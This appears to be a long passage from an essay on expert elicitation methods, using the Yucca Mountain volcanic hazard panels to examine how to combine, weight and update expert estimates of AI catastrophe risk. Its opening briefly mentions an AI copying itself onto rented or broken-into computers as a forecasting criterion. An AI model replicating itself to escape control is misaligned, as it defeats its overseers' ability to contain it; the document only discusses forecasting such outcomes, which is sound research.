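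Even this question was unclear. One reader asked whether an AI would pass if it copied itself onto rented cloud computers, or whether it had to break into secure private ones, which would be much harder.

Individual participants did have questions that mattered more to them. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to the current estimate:

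0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

A comparable event for a sceptic at 1% would raise the estimate to about 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought this was probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new information.

The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and how severe it would be.

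In SSHAC's terms, the organisers had recruited two groups of proponents. A follow-up could ask each participant to act as an evaluator and put both starting points on a logic tree. Suppose a sceptic accepts that the risk would be 33% if the concerned group's model were right. An overall estimate of 0.12% then leaves room for a weight of at most

0.12 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.4%

on that model. The sceptic would have to explain why it deserves less than one chance in 200, or argue that the risk would be far below 33% even if the model were right. A concerned participant would have to defend the weight they gave to slow change in the same way. Some might keep their original estimates, but the others could see which judgment to question.

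## Combining the experts' answers

The interviews for the volcanic study produced ten probability distributions for how often magma would cut through the repository, but the performance assessment needed one. Another reason to combine answers, according to Winkler and colleagues, is that several experts together should describe the state of knowledge better than any one of them, much as the average of several measurements is usually more accurate than a single one.

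Organisers can combine the experts' answers in two ways. In behavioural aggregation, the experts discuss the question until they agree, or at least come closer to agreeing. In mechanical aggregation, the analysts put the separate answers into a formula.

### Agreement by discussion

Kotra and colleagues thought discussion helped most when experts disagreed because of unstated basic assumptions. Two hydrologists might give very different figures for seepage because one assumes today's rainfall and the other a wetter climate. Once they notice this, the disagreement may disappear. But other disagreements remain even when the experts fully understand each other, and a group that pushes for a single answer may reach it only because some members have stopped arguing.

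This problem arose in the NRC's 1992–93 trial elicitation on climate. *Use of expert judgment elicitation to predict future climate* (DeWispelare, Gureghian and colleagues, 1994) presents five climatologists' predictions for the area around Yucca Mountain over the next 10,000 years. *The use of probability elicitation in the high-level nuclear waste regulation program* (1995) describes how the interviewers questioned each climatologist separately about conditions at seven future dates. They used the fractile technique, in which an expert gives the value that a quantity has, for example, a 5% chance of falling below, then the value for 50%, and so on until there are enough points to draw a distribution.

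Afterwards the climatologists met to look for a consensus. Kotra and colleagues report that the elicitation team had considerable difficulty constructing a joint answer, because the climatologists' answers varied widely and they held to them firmly. The team then tried a formula, which was faster, easier and simple to document. The five climatologists had trouble agreeing even though they had all visited the site and trained together, and no licence depended on the outcome. It is therefore not surprising that the much larger Persuasion Tournament, whose participants communicated mostly in writing, did not reach agreement either.

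The NRC staff still wanted experts to talk to one another, because they thought well-organised discussion was worth the risk of one person dominating. If the experts still disagreed afterwards, the staff expected the analysts to combine their answers with a formula. SSHAC, the earthquake committee, had suggested mixing the two methods. Analysts would show the experts a preliminary combined result, explain the assumptions behind the formula, and let them revise their answers. MIT's Delphi study did something similar in writing.

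If discussion produced a shared view, Kotra and colleagues wanted each expert's own record to show it. They warned that a unanimous opinion without such records would generally not be good enough for licensing. A reviewer could not tell whether each expert had reached the same conclusion or some had deferred to others.

### Three formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probability distributions. For the probability of a single event, it is

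p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to one. With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean. The formula works like an extra fork at the start of a logic tree, with one branch for each expert. It treats the experts as rival models and each weight as the chance that the expert's model is the right one to use.

The linear pool suits a performance assessment because the expected dose from an event is proportional to the event's probability. Running the whole model once for each expert's probability and averaging the ten doses gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first.

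The median is the middle answer when analysts sort the answers, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if the number of experts is even. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. Using the median makes sense if extreme answers are mostly mistakes, but it discards information if they are not.

Experts' median probabilities also may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three possible outcomes, one of which must happen. Each expert gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. The means are about 33% each and add up to 100%. MIT's team had a good reason to use means, because its experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm.

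The geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes the nth root:

p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean averages ratios instead of differences, so its value for 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while the arithmetic mean is about 5%. Using the geometric mean makes sense if an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If any expert answers zero, the result is zero, whatever the others answer.

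Taking the geometric mean of probabilities is also inconsistent, because the mean for an event happening and the mean for it not happening usually add up to less than 100%. Analysts can avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and converting the result back into a probability.

All three formulas give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which is reasonable only if the experts are interpreting much the same evidence. Suppose two doctors start from a 50% chance that a patient has a disease. Each runs a different, independent test and raises the estimate to 80%, which multiplies the odds by four. Together the tests multiply the odds by 16, so the right answer is 94%, but any average of the two doctors' estimates is 80%. The volcanic panel's organisers had given all ten experts the same data, so averaging was sensible. It is probably also sensible for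 AI experts, many of whom have read the same arguments.

### The ten volcanologists' answers

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives each expert's results by name. The table lists them from lowest mean to highest, with the expected number of intersections per billion years and the range that the expert was 90% sure contained the true frequency.

| Expert | Mean | 90% range | Largest source of the expert's own uncertainty |
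|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 to 4.3 | Estimating the rate from few events |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 to 18 | Spatial model |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 to 15 | Estimating the rate from few events |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 to 31 | Estimating the rate from few events |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.74 to 35 | Time period |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 | Estimating the rate from few events |
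| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 | Estimating the rate from few events |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 | Estimating the rate from few events |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 | Spatial model |
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 | Estimating the rate from few events |
| All ten, equally weighted | 15 | 0.54 to 49 | |

The highest mean is about 20 times the lowest. Duffield relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and expected almost all future events to stay within Crater Flat, so in his model magma would usually need a long dike to reach the repository. Hackett also preferred a zone that left the repository outside the most active area, but he gave some weight to alternatives that put the repository inside that area or spread the activity outwards. Duffield's 90% range ends at 4.3, below the lower ends of Hackett's and Thompson's ranges.

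The organisers had intended from the start to weight the experts equally, and decided at the end that equal weights were appropriate. The combined distribution had a mean of 15 per billion years and a 90% range from 0.54 to 49. Its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The second part, the disagreement between experts, makes up the one-third of the variance mentioned earlier. Kuntz's own 90% range spans a factor of almost 100, slightly more than the whole panel's range. One careful expert's answer would therefore have shown most of the panel's uncertainty.

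The combined mean mattered because of the NRC's threshold for ignoring an event, one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. That is 10 per billion years. Four of the ten experts' means were below it, although Kuntz's 9.9 only just was. The three formulas, applied to the ten means in the table, give:

- arithmetic mean: 145.6 ÷ 10 ≈ 14.6
- median: halfway between 11 and 14, or 12.5
- geometric mean: about 10.7

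All three averages are above 10, so on these figures DOE could not have justified leaving volcanoes out of its assessment by choosing a different one. But the geometric mean is only 7% above 10, and it would have been about 9.5 if either Hackett or Thompson had declined to take part. The arithmetic mean would have been at least 12.5 whichever expert was missing.

### Would another panel have given the same answer?

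To test how much the results depended on who was on the panel, the analysts combined the answers of every possible smaller panel, including all 252 groups of five. Among panels of more than five experts, the mean and the upper end of the range varied relatively little. The lower end varied more, because very low estimates depended on details such as where an expert had drawn the edge of a volcanic zone. The number of past eruptions limited how high anyone's estimate could reasonably go.

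They then used bootstrapping, which simulates new panels by drawing at random from the existing one. For each of 1,000 simulated panels, the computer picked ten experts and put each back after picking, so one panel might include Thompson twice and Duffield not at all. The results were again stable. The analysts concluded that repeating the whole study with different experts would probably not give a significantly different answer. (DOE did later update the study, in 2008.)

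Whether the answer was stable enough depends on its use. The six lowest expert means in the table average 7.8 per billion years and the six highest average 20.7, so a panel of six could have fallen on either side of the threshold of 10. A panel would have needed at least eight of these experts to guarantee an average above 10. Bootstrapping the ten means gives a 90% range from just under 10 to about 20. This is narrow compared with the panel's overall range of 0.54 to 49, and the variation would hardly affect an assessment that used the whole distribution. A rule based only on whether the mean was above 10 would usually, but not always, give the same result.

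Bootstrapping also assumes that the panel represents all the qualified experts. It can only resample the answers of the ten people who took part, so if they all shared a mistaken assumption, all 1,000 simulated panels would share it too.

### Two earthquake studies with different answers

The seismic studies of the 1980s had shown the NRC how much the method of combining experts' answers could matter. The agency sponsored Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's study, which estimated the hazard at 69 reactor sites, and recommended that the nuclear industry do its own. A group of power companies paid the Electric Power Research Institute to study 56 of the same sites. Livermore elicited its experts individually, while the institute used teams of specialists from different fields, formed within companies and other organisations. Each team had some freedom in how it divided up the problem.

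Livermore itself made the 1987 comparison that traced the different results mainly to aggregation, so the finding was not independent. The laboratory later went back to its experts to improve its estimates of their uncertainty, which suggests that the aggregation formula was not the only problem.

SSHAC reviewed both studies when it wrote its guidance, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The committee called it its most important conclusion that such results differ because of procedure, not technical disagreements. Disagreement among experts had led to disagreement about how much shaking engineers should design a site to withstand. Livermore's results circulated in two versions, one with all five ground-shaking experts and one without the fifth, so engineers could see how much difference one person made.

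Anyone comparing two surveys on AI catastrophe should check how each combined its answers before looking for a change in expert opinion.

### Equal weights and outliers

Kotra and colleagues did not require DOE to combine the experts' answers or prescribe a formula for doing so, but they expected that following their nine steps would tend to make equal weights the most appropriate choice. Every expert has met the same criteria, received the same data and training, and had to respond to contrary evidence, so the organisers have little basis for giving one person's judgment twice the weight of another's. Unequal weights would also let an agency with a stake in the result influence it after seeing the answers.

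The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board asked the staff when unequal weights would be justified. The staff declined to speculate and told DOE to document its reasons for whatever weights it used. Unequal weights could be based on each expert's score on test questions with known answers. In the volcanic study, fairly large changes in the weights would have made little difference to the decision. Tripling the weight of each of the four experts with the lowest means would have given a combined mean of 10.5, still above the threshold.

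The staff were stricter about keeping individual answers. Whatever formula DOE used, it had to keep every expert's judgment, give it to the NRC, and let reviewers trace its effect on the combined result. Without this record, a reviewer who doubted Duffield's reasoning could not remove his answer and recalculate. If a survey later showed that Crater Flat extended further east than some experts had assumed, DOE would also need the record to find out whose estimates depended on that boundary.

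Kotra and colleagues also wanted the team to thoroughly document the reasons for outliers (opinions far from those of the other experts) and to ask the experts involved to comment on the opposing views. If wide disagreement persisted, the team should not hide it by averaging. DOE could include each view in its performance assessment, or use the differing views as the extremes in a sensitivity analysis, which reruns the model with one input changed to see how much the result changes.

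As an invented example, suppose that eruptions add 3 millirem to the yearly dose at the panel's mean frequency of 15, and that everything else adds 7, for a total of 10 millirem against the limit of 15. Eruptions would add about 0.3 millirem at Duffield's frequency and 6.6 at Thompson's. The total would be at most 13.6, so the repository would pass whichever expert was right, and the regulator would not need to settle their disagreement. If Thompson's figure had pushed the total to 16, the regulator would know that this disagreement needed more work.

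### Five answers about AI

The volcanologists' means differed by a factor of about 20. Estimates of AI catastrophe can differ much more, which makes the choice of formula matter far more. The table shows the three averages for an invented panel of five people who answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. It also shows how the averages change when one person changes their answer or leaves.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
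|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers | 12.6% | 2% | 2.5% |
| The 50% answer becomes 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 2.8% |
| The 0.1% answer becomes 0.001% | 12.6% | 2% | 1.0% |
| The person who said 50% leaves | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| The person who said 0.1% leaves | 15.8% | 6% | 5.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, which makes up about four-fifths of the sum. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the lowest answer, which is a weakness here because people find very small probabilities especially hard to state. The person who said 0.1% might as easily have written 0.001%, which would have cut the geometric mean by more than half.

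Neither change to the extreme answers affects the median. But the median triples when the person who said 0.1% leaves, because the middle answers are far apart. It also doesn't reflect how worried a minority is, since the two most worried people could both raise their answers to 99% and the median would still be 2%.

A newspaper could accurately report that the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 13%, or that the typical expert's estimate is 2%. Many readers would take the first figure as the typical expert's view, although four of the five experts gave a lower number. Readers given only the second figure wouldn't learn that one of the five thinks catastrophe is as likely as not.

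The median shows what a typical expert thinks. A government comparing the expected harm from AI with that from pandemics needs the mean, for the same reason that a performance assessment does. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the expected number of deaths is about 100 million with the mean and 16 million with the median. But most of the 100 million comes from one expert's answer, so the government should ask that expert for reasons before relying on it.

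### Reporting a panel's estimate

Some panels split into two distinct groups. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The average of those medians is about 10% and their geometric mean is about 1.5%, but neither figure represents either group's view. The researchers sensibly reported the groups separately, and other organisers could do the same when answers form two clusters.

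If the question has several parts, the analysts should calculate each expert's overall answer before combining the experts' answers. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. One expert gives the first step 90% and the second 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each expert's answers imply a 9% chance of catastrophe. If the analysts average the experts' probabilities for each step first, they get 50% for both steps and 25% overall, nearly three times either expert's figure.

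The volcanic analysts avoided this by working through each expert's whole logic tree and combining only the final frequencies. Similarly, in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent and then took the median of the shares. Models that combine experts' answers separately for each step of an attack, and surveys that publish only the median for each question, can create the same distortion.

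The spread of a panel's answers can also make the experts look more certain than they are. A chart of only the volcanologists' ten means would have left out two-thirds of the variance. Surveys that ask each person for one probability produce this type of chart. Organisers could ask each expert for a small logic tree as well, such as a probability of catastrophe if AI progress is slow, another if it is fast, and a weight for each. They could then distinguish someone who answers 10% because both cases look similar from someone who thinks the risk is either 1% or 40%.

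One sentence could report all this for the invented panel: "Five experts gave answers from 0.1% to 50%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 12.6%." If a larger survey published its individual answers, other researchers could combine them with their own formula. The organisers could also run the volcanic study's bootstrapping test and report how much each average changes from one simulated panel to the next. This would take a computer only seconds, even with hundreds of respondents.

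## Testing experts on known answers and updating their estimates

The volcanic panel's organisers gave all ten experts the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, the Classical Model. Organisers using this model test the experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will, and give more weight to the experts who do well.

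### Scoring an expert

*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes a procedure in which the expert gives three numbers for each seed question: the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall in the four bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or about one, nine, nine and one times in 20 questions.

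The calibration score measures how far the expert's record departs from this pattern. The analysts first calculate

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where N is the number of seed questions, each s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, and each p is the share that should have (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). An empty band contributes zero. D is zero for a perfect record and grows as the record gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck. Analysts read it from a standard statistical table, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

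A well-calibrated expert may still give ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analysts take the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and widen it a little at both ends. If r is the share of this interval that a band covers, the expert's score on the question is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

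(This version applies when the analysts treat all values in the interval as equally likely beforehand.) The narrower the expert's ranges, the higher the score. The analysts average it over all the questions, and then

weight = calibration score × information score

except that an expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight at all.

In an invented example, three experts answer 20 seed questions. Expert A's 90% ranges always cover the middle 40% of the interval, B's the middle 20% and C's the middle 80%.

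| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 95.6% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 1.9% |
| C | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 2.5% |

B is overconfident, because eight of the 20 answers fell outside B's ranges when only about two should have. B's information score is twice A's, but A's calibration score is about 100 times B's, so A gets nearly all the weight, as Cooke intended. The calibration score changes much faster than the information score as an expert's ranges change, so the information score mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

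With the cut-off, experts get the best long-run score only by stating what they really believe. This requirement does not determine the cut-off's level, so the analysts try different levels, combine the experts at each one, score each combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the level that scores best. This often excludes experts with good scores of their own. In the example, any cut-off above 0.24 would exclude every expert except A.

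### Do the weights improve the answer?

Analysts who choose experts' weights to fit the seed questions and then check the result on the same questions will overestimate how well the method performs. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights using some of the seed questions and testing the combination on the rest.

In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen made an early check of performance weights. He left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer with experts weighted by how well they answered the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to his method, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting that same question.

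Colson and Cooke answered with a larger test in 2017, in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. For 33 professional studies carried out since 2006, they set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The advantage came from information, since the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had worse calibration, at roughly three-quarters of the equal-weight score. A regulator who mainly fears a range that is too narrow could therefore prefer equal weights.

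Critics also question whether seed questions measure expertise in the subject. Bolger and Rowe argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit, because it is hard to build a reliable test of that expertise. The model's supporters can reply that equal weights also rest on an assumption, that all the experts have the same amount of expertise. This disagreement matters most when the seed questions are easy to write and only loosely related to the organisers' main question.

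The 33 studies give firmer evidence against a narrower practice, averaging the experts' percentiles, which means taking the mean of everybody's 5% figure, then of everybody's 50% figure, and so on. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, the averaged range is 45 to 55, which both experts think is almost impossible. A linear pool would keep both original ranges. Cooke reports that averaging percentiles had the best combined score in only four of the 33 studies. In 18 of them its calibration was poor enough for a conventional statistical test to reject it, and in nine the odds against it were worse than 1,000 to one. Averaging respondents' low and high estimates to summarise an AI survey is the same method.

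### Why the volcanic panel took no test

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* calls its approach "process aggregation". The organisers tried to make it fair to weight the experts equally by giving them the same preparation and having each one agree that the others' interpretations were valid alternatives. Organisers using this approach try to prevent differences in the quality of judgment instead of measuring them afterwards.

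Performance weights would also have been risky to defend. If the experts' answers to the seed questions had put nearly all the weight on Wendell Duffield, the estimated frequency of intersection would have been about 1.6 per billion years, and DOE could have left volcanoes out of its assessment. The estimate would have been about 33 per billion years if the answers had favoured George Thompson. Opponents of the repository would have examined every seed question for its effect on the result.

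Testing was possible, though. Cooke lists studies that used the Classical Model for volcanic hazards at Vesuvius and for tectonic hazards to radioactive waste sites in Japan. DOE's drilling into buried rocks near Yucca Mountain in 2005 and 2006 later provided ideal seed questions. The organisers could have asked each volcanologist beforehand for the depth and age of the rock in each hole, and scored the answers as the results came in.

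### What to ask AI experts

A good seed question has an answer that the experts don't know but the organisers will soon learn, and answering it takes the same kind of judgment as the real question. Questions about AI's abilities are the easiest to find. Organisers could ask what score the next major model will get on a benchmark, or what the result of an uplift study will be. If groups that test AI systems shared their unpublished results in confidence, the organisers could score the answers the same day. Employees of AI companies might already know some of the answers and would have to skip those questions.

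Catastrophe also depends on how people react, and seed questions about their reactions take more work. A panel might estimate what share of companies will install an urgent security fix within 30 days, or how long a government will take to act after an AI accident. Historical questions, such as how many countries restricted a technology within a year of its first fatal accident, would work best in a supervised session, because respondents at home can look up the answers.

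Calibration scores distinguish experts less reliably when there are few seed questions. If A and B in the example had answered only ten, with the same proportions in each band, their calibration scores would have been 0.83 and 0.10. A's score would be eight times B's instead of 100 times, and luck could more easily reverse their order. Cooke reports that performance weighting did better in studies with more seed questions, while equal weighting was unaffected.

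Experts' errors on AI questions also tend to be correlated. An expert who underestimates the pace of progress will guess too low on every benchmark, but the calibration score counts each miss as separate evidence. Ten benchmark questions may therefore amount to only two or three independent tests. A better set would mix benchmark questions with questions about accidents, laws and markets.

LEAP could collect a record of its experts' accuracy with little extra work, since the outcomes of many of its monthly questions become known while the project is still running. The Forecasting Research Institute could then publish a performance-weighted estimate of the risk alongside the ordinary median. If the two agreed, readers would learn that the panel's best short-term forecasters are about as worried as the rest.

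### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

The Persuasion Tournament has already provided something like a seed test. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions once the answers were known, and found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the specialists and the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress, judging by the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the results AI had achieved by mid-2025.

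| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

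The superforecasters had earned that title through accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. They had in effect been selected with seed questions, but their skill did not carry over to AI benchmarks. Seed questions from a different field can therefore give weight to the wrong experts.

But the participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies, including cheap hydrogen made with renewable energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

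Participants' short-term accuracy did not correlate with their views on existential risk, so performance weights would have had no consistent effect on the tournament's risk estimate. But if most of the weight had gone to three people, the estimate could have moved a long way depending on whether those three happened to be worried.

### From benchmarks to rare disasters

Someone who underrated AI's progress has probably also underrated the chance that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Correcting this should raise their estimate of the risk, but perhaps by less than one might expect. In the survey after the tournament, both groups gave higher probabilities of extinction when they assumed that AI could replace human labour by 2070, but their estimates still differed by a factor of six. The benchmark results provide little evidence about this disagreement, which concerns what powerful AI would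 do and whether people could stop it.

Tests of short-term forecasts also cannot check very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another gives 0.1%. The chance of at least one disaster is 63% if the first is right and about 10% if the second is right, so seeing one disaster or none would be only moderate evidence about which of them was right. Nobody has 100 independent questions that resemble human extinction. The Classical Model's usual percentiles don't test such small probabilities either, because they only go down to one in 20.

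Short-term scores are more useful for the parts of an estimate than for the whole. If an expert's overall probability comes from a logic tree, the organisers can score the forecasts that feed the early forks, such as how capable AI will be in two years. They could then weight experts differently at those forks and equally at the later ones, where nobody has a record. Cooke describes a related option where an expert's weight varies from question to question. Experts who know little about a subject can give a wide range, which reduces their influence on it. Cooke adds that this seems to work better as experts get more training, although the evidence is anecdotal.

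### Panels made of language models

Human panels take months to organise. In 2026 one research team ran a Delphi study with language models instead of people. It assigned the models different expert personas and kept the usual rounds of giving reasons and revising estimates. Nobody can observe the quantities such panels estimate, so the team tested whether the models met conditions that any reliable estimator should meet. Their answers had to be accurate and well calibrated on related questions that could be checked, and had to respond to evidence.

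The tests covered cybersecurity risk from AI and the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise, using three benchmarks and three earlier studies with human experts. The estimates improved steadily as the team supplied more evidence, and agreed with those of the human panels on most quantities. The estimates' correlation with the known answers was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

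A high correlation shows that the models put the probabilities in the right order, but the numbers can be wrong. If the true probabilities are 10%, 20% and 40% and a model gives 30%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every answer is 20 points too high, so the separate tests of calibration matter. The personas are also unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same training. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, 100 personas would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts. The models may also have been trained on the published results of the human panels they are reproducing.

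The main advantage of a panel of AI models is that a team can rerun it at any time. The team can remove one piece of evidence to see how much the answer depended on it, or add a new finding the day it appears. For AI catastrophe, organisers could use such reruns to find out which new evidence is important enough to put to human experts. The models' own estimate of the danger from AI would be harder to defend, because the companies that trained them have an interest in the answer.

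### When evidence arrives after the panel has gone home

Kotra and colleagues wanted DOE to describe in detail how it updated an elicitation's results when new data led it to re-examine them, but they left the method open. DOE could use Bayes' theorem to adjust the existing answers, or it could interview the same experts again or interview different ones. The new data might also settle the question and make a second elicitation unnecessary.

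Bayes' theorem needs no new meeting if the experts have said in advance what they would expect to see. For example, suppose an expert gives a 20% weight to a fast-progress model of AI, in which the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and 80% to a slow one, in which it is 1%. The overall estimate is 4.8%. The expert also thinks that AI has an 80% chance of passing a certain test this year if the fast model is right, and 30% if the slow one is. If AI passes, the weight on the fast model becomes

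(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

and the estimate rises to 8.6%. If AI fails, the weight drops to about 7% and the estimate to 2.3%. This works only for evidence that the expert foresaw. If the news suggests a third model that nobody had put on the tree, the organisers have to go back to the experts.

### The buried volcanoes

DOE had to make this decision soon after the 1996 volcanic study. The experts had allowed for a few volcanoes hidden under the sediment of nearby basins. Basalt contains magnetic minerals, so an aircraft carrying a magnetometer can detect buried basalt as a small distortion in the Earth's magnetic field. The US Geological Survey finished a regional survey in 1999 and found about 20 of these distortions, more than the panel had considered.

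DOE calculated that additional buried volcanoes in Crater Flat, west of the repository, would raise the mean frequency only modestly, and sent this analysis to the NRC in 2002. The NRC staff replied that the analysis did not give them an adequate basis for judging the effect. In 2003 DOE agreed to do more fieldwork and update the elicitation.

The location of the anomalies mattered more than their number. Perry, Cogbill and colleagues report in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data* that young buried volcanoes east of Yucca Mountain could raise the hazard about tenfold. The known young volcanoes all lay to the south and west, so the experts' models gave the eastern side a low rate of volcanism. The team thought the eastern anomalies were older basalt, broken up by faults and covered by sediment, but they needed samples to show it.

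A helicopter survey in 2004 found 33 anomalies that could be either buried volcanoes or broken blocks of tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash. DOE planned to drill ten, starting with those that could affect the hazard most, and drilled seven. Most of the buried basalt dated from the Miocene, which ended about 5 million years ago. The youngest buried volcanoes were about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 km south of the site. Volcanoes had not erupted to the east since the Miocene, so the drilling ruled out a tenfold increase.

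Meanwhile, DOE had convened a second panel, which first met in October 2004. Six of its eight members had served on the 1996 panel. One of the newcomers, Charles Connor, had presented models to the first panel while working for the NRC's research contractor and had since moved to a university. The organisers interviewed each expert twice, with a workshop in between, in line with the first panel's advice to start eliciting earlier. They asked about the next million years as well as the next 10,000.

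*The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) gives the new 90% range as about 0.6 to 100 intersections per billion years, compared with 0.54 to 49 in the 1996 report. The mean rose slightly, and the median fell slightly. (The 2008 comparison uses a 1996 mean of 17 instead of 15, probably because DOE had recalculated the old result for a changed tunnel layout.) Because the mean stayed above the NRC's threshold of 10, DOE still had to include volcanoes in its assessment.

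More evidence had widened the experts' combined range. The researchers attribute this to a broader set of models for where and when volcanoes erupt, and to more complicated descriptions of what an eruption looks like. Bruce Crowe's written account in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* describes how this happened for one expert. The new dates and boreholes made Crowe more confident about when and where past eruptions had occurred. But they also supported a rarer type of event, in which separate clusters of volcanoes spread over more than 28 km erupt at about the same time. The first panel had underestimated the uncertainty about such events. Crowe's model now had to include them, though only in a future where a new cycle of volcanic activity begins.

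The change in membership complicates the comparison. The six experts who returned had a mean of 17.7 per billion years in 1996, compared with 14.6 for all ten. If those six had kept their estimates and the two newcomers had matched their mean, the overall mean would still have risen by about a fifth. A slight rise in the mean is therefore weak evidence that the drilling made anyone more worried.

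The final report is dated September 2008, three months after DOE applied for its licence, nine years after the survey that prompted the update, and twelve years after the original study.

### Updating when the subject keeps changing

DOE could wait because volcanoes change slowly. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length, mostly for software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the length would double five times during an 18-month elicitation like the first volcanic study. An expert interviewed early might be thinking of AI systems that can do a day's work, while the systems available by the final report could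 do a month's.

Surveys are faster but also go out of date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a poll from April and May 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. At METR's rate, task length more than tripled between that poll and METR's report in November. The panellists may have expected this, in which case they have no reason to change their dates, but readers can't tell unless the panellists also said what progress they expected by November.

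The simplest remedy would be for LEAP to repeat a few core questions with identical wording every six months, including the probability of catastrophe in the slow and rapid scenarios. It would also need to ask people how likely they think each scenario is, since AI progress may change those probabilities without changing either conditional estimate. The institute could report the change among people who answered both times separately from the result for the whole panel, to avoid the volcanic update's problem with membership.

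Experts who are asked for estimates frequently may copy their last answer to appear consistent or overreact to the week's news, and busy ones may stop replying. Many judgments about AI don't need monthly updates. Experts' views on how governments behave in a crisis probably change slowly, whereas their views on what AI can do may change with each major model. Organisers could update the capability forks of a logic tree as new test results arrive, and hold full interviews about the rest once a year.

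The organisers should also decide in advance which events would reopen the questions early. Possible triggers include:

- an AI system passing a test that panellists had named as important to their estimates
- task length growing much faster or slower than the panel had forecast
- an AI accident that kills dozens of people
- a government restricting or taking control of advanced AI systems

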